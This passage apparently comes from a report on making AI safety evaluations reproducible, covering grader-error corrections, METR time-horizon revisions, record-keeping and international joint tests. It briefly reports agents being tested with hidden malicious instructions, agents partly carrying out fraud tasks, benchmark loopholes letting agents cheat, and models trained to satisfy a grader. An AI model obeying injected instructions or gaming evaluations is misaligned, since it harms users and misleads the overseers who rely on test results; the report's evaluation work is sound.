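A team without stored answers can still compare the two scores by applying the correction that turned grader A's reading of 6.4% into 5.0%:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

These are violation rates, so a score of 0.92 becomes 0.08. Suppose the old grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and the new one has 0.95 for both.

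| | Observed violation rate | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old grader | 8% | 0.06 / 0.78 | 7.7% |
| Old model, new grader | 12% | 0.07 / 0.90 | 7.8% |
| New model, new grader | 10% | 0.05 / 0.90 | 5.6% |

Like regrading, the correction turns the apparent decline into an improvement of about two points. The two estimates for the old model also agree closely, which is some evidence that the error rates are right.

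The formula becomes unstable with a weak grader because the formula's divisor is then small. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 flags 60% of violating answers and 40% of acceptable ones, so the rate it reports differs by only 20 percentage points between a model that always breaks the policy and one that never does. Each point of error in the reported rate becomes five points of error in the corrected rate.

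The next table compares this grader with a strong one at a true rate of 5%. The last two rows show the effect of a small mistake in the specificity the team puts into the formula.

| | Strong grader (0.95 and 0.95) | Weak grader (0.60 and 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed violation rate | 9.5% | 41% |
| Corrected rate | 5% | 5% |
| Corrected rate, specificity set 2 points too low | 2.8% | −5.6% |
| Corrected rate, specificity set 2 points too high | 7.1% | 13.6% |

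A negative rate is impossible, so getting one is a sign that the error rates may not fit these answers. Rounding it up to zero would hide that sign. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the divisor is zero. The grader then flags violating and acceptable answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

Even the strong grader's corrected rate moves by more than two points, so a team comparing models one point apart should either estimate specificity very precisely or regrade.

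### Maps and shared prompts

A team can fit a map from old scores to new ones by scoring several models on both versions and drawing a curve through the pairs of scores. It can then convert the scores of models that it tested only on the old version. A map can't work if the new version ranks the models in a different order, for the same reason that no single conversion rule can undo a change in a grader's weights. A map is least reliable for models that score above or below all the models used to fit it.

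Exam boards face a similar problem every year, because they can't reuse a whole exam that students have already seen. They can carry over some questions and use these to compare the difficulty of the two exams. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests this for Hugging Face's public rankings of open models. It points out that scores from the first and second versions of the leaderboard aren't comparable, but that both versions include tasks from a benchmark called BIG-bench, which could link the two sets of scores.

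The simplest statistical model for this is the Rasch model, which also underlies the earlier correction for strict and lenient labellers. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the basic version, which has terms only for ability and difficulty:

log(chance of passing / chance of failing) = ability − difficulty

Suppose a current model passes 90% of the shared prompts and 75% of the new ones, and that the prompts within each set are equally hard. The log odds of passing are 2.2 and 1.1, so the new prompts are 1.1 units harder. A retired model passed 80% of the shared prompts, which is 1.4 in log odds. Its log odds on the new prompts would be about 0.3, a pass rate of 57%. The current model's pass rate is 15 points lower on the new prompts, while the retired model's would be 23 points lower, so subtracting the same number of points from every old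 score would be wrong.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues use a more flexible version that allows for several kinds of ability. They add datasets to a test suite one at a time and keep about 100 representative questions from each. Once they have estimated a question's properties, they keep those estimates fixed, because re-estimating everything with each new dataset would shift the scale, and earlier models' abilities would no longer be comparable with later ones.

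The method was tested on two collections of knowledge and reasoning questions, with 395 and 428 language models. Using 100 questions per dataset, it predicted a model's full score to within two to three percentage points on average. The error stayed low as datasets were added. On one collection, the predicted ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, though averaging 100 random questions already gave 0.91.

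An error of two to three points is too large for many safety comparisons. It is larger than the median gap between gpt-5.2-thinking and its successor in OpenAI's April card. Habba and colleagues also needed about 100 reference models for reliable results on one collection, although 25 were enough on the other. Few developers have that many models, so most would have to test other companies' models too.

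The method also can't correct for a change of grader, because a stricter grader would make every new target model look less safe. A team that changes its prompts and grader together should regrade the stored answers to the shared prompts before it fits the scale. If the shared prompts have leaked and new models have trained on them, those models will look safer than they are, and the new prompts will seem harder than they are.

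The reference models also have to cover a wide enough range of ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) assumes that a new model's ability lies within the range of the models used to set the scale. If it lies outside that range, there may be too few prompts near the new model's level to place it accurately on the scale, so the method generates new prompts.

Evaluators can compare scores from two versions with no prompts in common if they run the same models on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has the same language models answer every set of questions, then adjusts the scales until those models' overall results match. This is rarely practical with students, who can't sit every exam, but evaluators can run stored open-weight models on every version.

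All these scales rely on the old and new prompts measuring the same thing, which is doubtful for safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate three separate abilities from their suite of safety benchmarks, and advise evaluators to check whether a benchmark aligns with the other scores before combining them. Refusing bomb-making requests and resisting flattery, for example, could easily need separate scales.

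### METR's time horizon

METR has published an unusually detailed account of changing evaluation versions. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures capability rather than compliance with a policy, but METR prioritizes models whose results help assess the risks of AI autonomy.

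Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form,

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the odds of success on a 30-minute task are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%.

Version 1.1, released in January 2026, changed the tasks and the harness together. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let agents cheat. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own harness, with Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute.

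METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer public, some very old ones would have needed major changes to the software around them, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table gives the horizons in minutes for the seven models whose old and new figures it lists side by side.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
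| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single multiplier could convert the old figures, even though the order of the models is the same, because the figures for the two GPT-4 releases fell and those for the newer models rose. A more flexible conversion also does badly at the top of the range. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first six pairs of figures predicts about 530 minutes for Opus 4.5 on version 1.1, while METR's estimate was 320. METR's 95% interval, 170 to 729 minutes, includes both.

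METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is weak reassurance, because those intervals allow for an entirely different set of tasks, while the two versions share 102 tasks. Even so, the new estimate for GPT-4 1106 fell below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

The doubling time for horizons also changed. It fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations. If new estimates for those models had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run doubling time would have fallen too.

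METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts a slight change in what it is estimating in exchange for a better suite. Some readers took the revision as news about AI. The essay *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update and put current growth at about tenfold a year, but the old version's doubling time of 109 days since 2024 already implied that rate.

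### Task effects and harness effects

METR partly separated the effects of the new tasks from those of the new harness. It ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of those models on the new tasks in both harnesses. These three have a time horizon, in minutes, for all four combinations of task set and harness.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
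|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the harness accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. The new tasks support this, since the two harnesses gave nearly the same horizons on them. On the old tasks, however, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% and GPT-4o's by 35%, and both models succeeded significantly more often in Vivaria. METR suggests that both models were somewhat sensitive to each harness's prompts and tools.

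The size of the harness effect therefore depends on the tasks, and a team that measured it on only one suite could draw the wrong conclusion. For Opus 4.5, the new harness lowered the horizon from 289 to 270 minutes on the old tasks, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. METR ran no such comparison for GPT-5, so readers can't tell how much of its 55% rise came from the harness and how much from the tasks. METR published the data for both versions, but it didn't separate the effect of adding tasks from the effect of correcting the human times for 26 existing ones.

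### The modelling fix

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised large values of β, which sets the curve's steepness, so every curve was too shallow. Suppose an agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. With β at 1, the curve falls to 50% at 16 hours, which is the fitted horizon. Lowering β to 0.8 makes the curve shallower and raises the horizon to almost 23 hours.

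METR reports that correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The fix changed only the analysis, so METR could recalculate the horizons from stored results without running any model again. Recalculating this way is the easiest way to link old and new scores, and it leaves no doubt about why the scores changed.

The suite was still called version 1.1 after the fix, so horizons published in February and April can have the same version number but come from different calculations. METR's results page has a dated log that includes the fix, so readers can tell the two apart if they know when each figure appeared.

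The fix was one of several analysis choices that matter more as agents approach the limit of the suite. With the fix, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, because the curve became steeper.

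Outside analysts have found similar problems with the level of the horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

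The doubling time is steadier than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time, much as a shared false-alarm rate cancels out of Google's relative scores. The choice of tasks affects models unequally, so it can change the doubling time. Version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by a fifth.

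### The state of the measure in late 2026

The expanded suite lasted only a few months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described it as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a central estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the central estimate literally. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

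METR published its next update on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research, and describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

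Longer tasks of the same kind extend the old scale, and models that score well above the minimum and well below the maximum on both suites can link the two. Open-ended tasks are harder to link to the earlier coding tasks because both what is measured and the grader are different. Open-ended tasks require judgement, and people have to decide whether the work is good.

### When to start a new series

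A team should not link scores from two versions that measure different things. A time horizon measured on coding tasks that software can check doesn't predict how well an agent chooses a research direction. A team also shouldn't link scores graded under a policy for chat answers to scores graded under a later policy for agents that run commands. A statistical method will still produce a converted score in these cases, but the score will be meaningless.

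Saturation also rules out converting old scores without new data, because no conversion can recover a difference between models that the old test didn't detect. The team can rerun those models on the new version if they are still available. Otherwise it should leave their scores on the old scale.

Sometimes two versions measure the same thing, but the link between them is too imprecise for the comparison a team wants to make. A link with a standard uncertainty of two points can't support a claim that a new model is one point safer. Uncertainty also builds up when a team links version 1 to version 2, then version 2 to version 3, and so on. Four independent links, each with a standard uncertainty of one point, have a combined uncertainty of two points, before adding any uncertainty in the scores themselves. Linking each new version directly to a stored reference model avoids this buildup.

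The team should set a limit on this uncertainty before it sees the converted scores, because it may otherwise be tempted to keep a link that makes the new model look better. It can test the link by leaving out one model that it has scored on both versions and predicting that model's new score from the others. If the prediction misses by more than the limit, the team should start a new series, show the break in any chart, and keep the old scores available under their own version and date.

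## What a reproducible safety evaluation would require

A team can regrade old answers or link two evaluation versions only if it kept the necessary material. How much it needs to keep depends on how thoroughly other people should be able to check the score. They could recompute it from stored verdicts, regrade the stored answers, rerun the whole evaluation, or measure the same thing independently.

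### Four ways to check a score

Suppose a developer reports that a model broke the policy in 4.0% of its answers to 1,000 prompts.

An auditor starts by recomputing the rate. The stored verdicts include 40 violations, but the parser couldn't read the grader's verdict on another 100 answers, and the harness counted them as safe. Excluding them raises the rate from 4% (40 in 1,000) to 4.4% (40 in 900). The auditor needs only the scoring rule and a list of item numbers, categories and verdicts, which is harmless enough to publish. Recomputing also shows how the developer averaged its results. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a model's score on the knowledge test MMLU changes by several percentage points if evaluators average its 57 subjects instead of pooling all the questions. Many reports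 omit the averaging method.

The auditor then repairs the parser, regrades the stored answers and finds 15 violations among the 100 unread ones. The rate rises to 5.5%. This check requires the prompts, the full answers, the policy text and a working grader.

A rerun gives 8% because the developer had tested the model behind a content filter that API customers don't get. To discover this, the auditor needs the exact model snapshot, its safeguards, and the harness with all its settings. NAAIMES advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

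Finally, a second team writes its own tests from the same policy, without seeing the original prompts or harness, and reports 12%. The first team had asked only single questions, while the second also held longer conversations. Both figures may be correct for the prompts each team used, but the developer never said that its score covered only single questions.

| Check | What the developer must keep | Who needs access | Errors it can expose |
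|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | A verdict for every item, including unreadable and missing ones, and the scoring rule | Anyone | Wrong counts or weights, dropped items |
| Regrade | Prompts, answers, policy text, grader, its instructions and the parser | People cleared to read the answers | Grader drift, parser faults, unstable verdicts |
| Rerun | Target snapshot, safeguards, harness and settings | A team with access to the exact model | Misconfigured runs, unrecorded settings, chance variation in the answers |
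| Measure independently | The policy and a full definition of the measurand | A separate team with access to the model | Faults in the prompts or harness, one-sided readings of the policy |

Every published score should come with the material needed to recompute it and to regrade the model's outputs. The developer already has this material when it publishes, and storage is cheap. Ten thousand chat answers of 4,000 characters each take up about 40 megabytes. Agents produce more text, but even 790 runs of 2.5 million tokens each would need only about 8 gigabytes.

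A rerun should remain possible for as long as the developer offers the model or compares newer models with it. Independent measurement costs the most, so it makes sense mainly for scores that support a major decision, such as whether to release a model with new dangerous abilities.

Independent measurement is the most convincing check, but a disagreement between two teams is hard to explain without the other, easier checks. In the example, the second team's figure is eight points above the published one. Only the easier checks show that the parser accounts for 1.5 points of the gap, the filter for 2.5 and the choice of prompts for 4.

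### The minimum record

A published score needs the following record behind it.

| Item | Details | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Snapshot, provider, system prompt, safeguards | Yes |
| Grader | Snapshot, or revision hash for open weights, and votes per answer | Yes |
| Grader instructions | Full text | Yes, unless they reveal secret test items |
| Policy | Version, date and labelling guide | Yes |
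| Harness | Release, commit hash, time limits and computing resources | Yes |
| Sampling settings | All settings for both the target model and the grader | Yes |
| Parser | Its rules, and what happens to unreadable verdicts | Yes |
| Item counts | Prompts sent, answered, graded, unreadable and excluded, by category | Yes |
| Raw answers and verdicts | Every prompt, answer, grader output and verdict | Verdicts only |
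| Anchor results | Sensitivity and specificity, with dates and numbers of labels | Yes |
| Uncertainty | The full budget and what it leaves out | Yes |

NAAIMES recommends recording the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the software, along with the model version, provider and settings. It also recommends keeping full logs of the target model's answers and the grader's assessments. The provider matters because companies that host the same open-weight model may run it at different numerical precision or with different input length limits.

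NAAIMES also recommends tagging each log as a debugging, development or final run. An auditor can then tell whether the developer published its planned final run or the most favorable of several attempts.

An evaluation log needs to record other sampling settings as well as the temperature. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which one model solved fewer hacking tasks at high temperatures, while another was much less sensitive to temperature. The second model also had top-p and top-k settings, which stop a model from choosing unlikely tokens. Seah and colleagues think these settings may explain the difference.

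The wording and layout of prompts can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues tested models on ARC, a set of science questions, with two common prompt styles. Switching from the first style to the second raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. They consider publishing the prompts necessary but not enough, and recommend releasing the exact evaluation code too. In one comparison they cite, three implementations of MMLU produced widely different scores and different model rankings.

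Yang and colleagues ask evaluators to report the share of the grader's verdicts that the parser could read and the rule for handling the rest. Tamba recommends publishing scores together with how often the grader's verdict changes when it grades the same response again. *Audit Cards* (2025), a more general proposal, surveys earlier work on what evaluation reports should contain, aiming to create a standard format.

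The developer should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored files on the day it publishes the score. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character in the files. An auditor who opens the archive two years later can use it to confirm that the archive still holds the original answers, and publishing it does not disclose them.

### How evaluation tools number their versions

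A version number is most useful when readers can tell from it whether two scores are comparable. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect harness, has a scheme for this, described in its *Task Versioning*. Each test has a label such as 3-D. Maintainers raise the number after any change that could make scores incomparable, such as a bug fix that affects results, a new prompt or different scoring logic. They raise the letter when a change affects how users start the test, such as a renamed parameter. A change log lists every new version.

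The other widely used library, Biderman and colleagues' lm-evaluation-harness, gives each test a single version number. Under its *Task Configuration Reference*, contributors should raise that number for any breaking change to the test's configuration file and document the change. Readers therefore have to check the notes to find out whether a new version affects scores. A configuration file can also take settings from a second file and call functions from a third, so editing either of those could change a test's scores without changing its own file or version number.

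The Inspect Evals label is more informative, but it doesn't fully cover the grader. According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results are comparable when two logs have the same version number, but this is too strong for a test such as the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* gives the default grader as "openai/gpt-4o", an undated name, and users can choose a different grader when they run the test. Two runs can therefore have the same version number but different graders. The software also skips gradings it can't read, so readers need the item counts too.

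A version label can make a grader change look minor. A sample entry in Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* labels a fix to how StrongREJECT selects its grader as version 2-B, where the letter marks interface changes. But if the fix leads to a different grader, every score could change. The collection also has a separate release number, and its rules classify a scorer fix as a "patch", the smallest kind of release.

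Tools could add an automatic fingerprint of the prompts, policy, grader name, instructions, parser and settings. The fingerprint would show that something had changed, and the maintainers' version number would show whether they expected the change to affect scores. Neither would show that a provider had replaced the model behind an unchanged name, so the record also needs anchor results.

### An overlap period

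A team that replaces an evaluation version should run the old and new versions side by side for a time. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, as an example. In February 2026, version 4 raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes, which could improve a model's results. The scores below are made-up examples from that guide.

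| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5 | 0.940 | 0.955 |

A reader who compares GPT-4o on version 3 with GPT-5 on version 4 sees a gain of 4.6 points. The gain is 3.1 points on version 3 and 3.5 on version 4. (With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, as in the example, none of these gains would be distinguishable from chance.)

Inspect Evals offers a choice between rerunning the older model on the new version of an evaluation and running the newer model on the old version. A team should do both at each transition and, if the newer model's gain over the older one clearly differs between versions, find out why.

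The old and new versions of the evaluation should overlap until the team has run the outgoing model, the new model and a stored reference model on both versions, and both graders on the anchor set. If the old grader is hosted, the team has to finish before the provider switches it off, so the team should begin this work when it starts to design the new version. If the prompts and the grader both change, the team can separate their effects by also having the new grader score the stored answers to the old prompts.

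While the old and new versions are both in use, the team should publish both scores, having decided in advance which will be the headline score. Otherwise it could pick whichever makes the new model look better.

### Comparing laboratories

In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends the same material to several laboratories. Each measures it with its usual method, without seeing the other results, and reports a value with a margin of error. The organiser can then calculate

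E = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the 95% margins of error of the laboratory's value and the reference value. If E is between −1 and 1, the stated margins are large enough to explain the difference.

Suppose experts find a violation rate of 5.0% ± 0.8 in a shared set of answers. A team that reports 6.2% ± 1.5 has an E of 0.7, which is acceptable. A team that reports 7.9% ± 1.5 has an E of 1.7. Its grader is probably too strict, or its uncertainty budget omits a source of uncertainty.

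For safety scores, the organiser could send every team the same stored answers, which would test only the grading. Sending the same model and policy instead would test the whole evaluation but make disagreements harder to explain. Starting with stored answers is more sensible, because teams that grade the same answers differently are unlikely to agree on a whole evaluation.

The network behind the NAAIMES guide, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run several joint tests. Its paper *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, a pilot before the network's opening meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot as a proof of concept, and the network chose an open Llama model to test.

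The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues report, was much larger. Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part. One half tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Participants translated its 156 English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, or left out details it needed to act safely.

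Two models acted as agents, two others acted as graders, and people also labelled the results. The table shows how much the results varied across languages.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, share of tasks passed (human labels) | 33% | 57% |
| Agent B, share of tasks passed (human labels) | 14% | 35% |
| Grader C, disagreement with people | 15% | 36% |
| Grader D, disagreement with people | 23% | 41% |

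Each agent attempted each task once per language. Agent A's average pass rate was 46%. With 156 tasks, a pass rate at that level has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

The graders and people disagreed for several reasons. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the graders wrongly classified the request as harmless. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In another case, a grader noted that the agent had started the task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

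Human labellers also disagreed with one another, for example about whether it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it, or whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. Some nearly always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case "not applicable". The published formula for the pass rate divides the number of passes by all tasks, so each "not applicable" lowers the rate as much as a failure. If 62 of 156 tasks pass and 16 are not applicable, the rate is 40%, but it would be 44% without those 16. The formula for disagreement between graders and human labellers does exclude "not applicable" cases.

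Singapore ran the main tests for this half of the exercise centrally, and each institute then labelled one to three languages, so it wasn't a full interlaboratory comparison. A low pass rate in Telugu could therefore come from the agent, the translation or unusually strict labellers. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors sometimes made tools fail. Australia, Japan and South Korea validated Singapore's English labels, but no other language was cross-checked. If every institute had also labelled the same English cases independently, the exercise could have measured differences in strictness directly.

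The other half tested hacking skills and came closer to comparing whole evaluations. The UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode. They began with the same baseline, including ten attempts per task, to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each institute then varied different settings, so most of the later results show the effects of those settings rather than differences between institutes.

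The researchers found faults in the tests when they read the logs. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed every attempt at another task, and in at least one of those attempts the model could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. A rerun with the same software would probably have repeated both faults, but a team that had built its own version of the tasks might have avoided them.

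A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed cases and 13% of the other's. The faults may not have caused all those failures, because the agents could often have solved the task another way. But the faults could affect one model more than another, so they may not cancel out when the models are compared.

Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller test of data leakage with more realistic tasks and tools. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* lists different opinions about a task and its context as one reason human and automated grading can disagree. This suggests that teams running joint tests should settle ambiguous cases in a shared labelling guide before comparing graders.

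### Leaks, dangerous answers and ageing graders

These requirements face several serious objections, the first of which is contamination. If developers publish their test prompts, future models may train on them and score well without being safer. Revealing even a test's format carries a similar risk. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to suit the format of a public leaderboard instead of improving the abilities it was meant to measure.

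Stored answers can also be dangerous. An archive of a model's failures on biological weapons questions would contain its most harmful answers and the prompts that produced them.

A restricted archive largely solves both problems. The developer publishes the verdicts, item counts and fingerprint, and lets approved auditors read the prompts and answers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends that evaluators document their methods, configurations and uncertainty openly, but withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological tests. For the most dangerous material, auditors could work on the developer's computers, so that no second copy exists.

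A restricted archive requires the public to trust the auditors. It also works only if the developer can't choose which answers the auditors see. Publishing the fingerprint and the item counts in advance makes it harder to remove inconvenient answers.

Once a provider withdraws a hosted grader, nobody can reproduce its grades, however detailed the record of the evaluation. A team can guard against this by also grading every evaluation with an open-weight model that it stores and runs on its own computers. The team can then use the same grader on answers from 2026 and 2030.

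A frozen grader becomes less accurate as new models answer in ways it misjudges, and a developer with access to it could train a model to satisfy it. Evaluators should therefore use the main grader for the headline score and the frozen one to check whether a change in that score came from a change in the main grader.

Suppose the violation rate falls from 5% to 3% after a team changes its main grader. If the frozen grader also shows a fall of about two points, the new grader is unlikely to be the cause. If the frozen grader shows no change, either the new grader is more lenient than the old one or the frozen grader can no longer detect a real improvement, so people need to label a sample of answers from both models. When fresh human labels show that the frozen grader's sensitivity or specificity has dropped too far, the team should run it alongside its replacement for a period, then retire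 it.

The last objection is cost. Human labels, reruns and independent measurement are the most expensive requirements, and small evaluators can't afford them for every score. NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. France's evaluation institute, whose advice AISI summarises, recommends identifying the decision the work will inform and the results that would change it, then starting with light tests. By that standard, a small team should save the answers and verdicts every time, since that costs almost nothing and can't be done later. It can reserve reruns for results close to a threshold that matters.

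### Outside evaluators with inside access

A developer could also give independent evaluators much the same access as its own staff, so that they could run checks that outside readers can't. At OpenAI, for example, they could recompute not_unsafe from the stored verdicts, regrade a random sample of answers, and check whether the grader or policy had changed between two system cards. They could publish the results without revealing the prompts. Readers would learn more from a sentence such as "we regraded 2,000 randomly chosen answers and found a violation rate of 3.1%, compared with the published 2.4%" than from a general assurance that the evaluation was sound.

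Access alone doesn't guarantee this. The agreed scope has to include the evaluation archive, and the evaluators need to choose the sample themselves, run their own anchor answers through the grader, and have the right to publish an unfavourable figure. The company also has to consent, and evaluators who hope to keep their access may hesitate to criticise it. Inside access can't restore what a company never saved, so it complements the minimum record but can't replace it.

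### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring such records. El Filali and Bedar (2026) cite two of its articles in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which in practice calls for repeatable evaluations. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

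El Filali and Bedar find that the Act gives little guidance on what an evaluation should contain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives somewhat more. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires evidence that model evaluations are reproducible and that they are valid inside and outside the test setting. A developer could use the four checks to show how far its scores meet that requirement.

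The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar note that it doesn't define sufficient evaluation. NIST has since drafted its guide to automated benchmarks. Keller and colleagues list standards for reporting results among the open questions in AI measurement, so developers decide for themselves which parts of the record to keep and publish.
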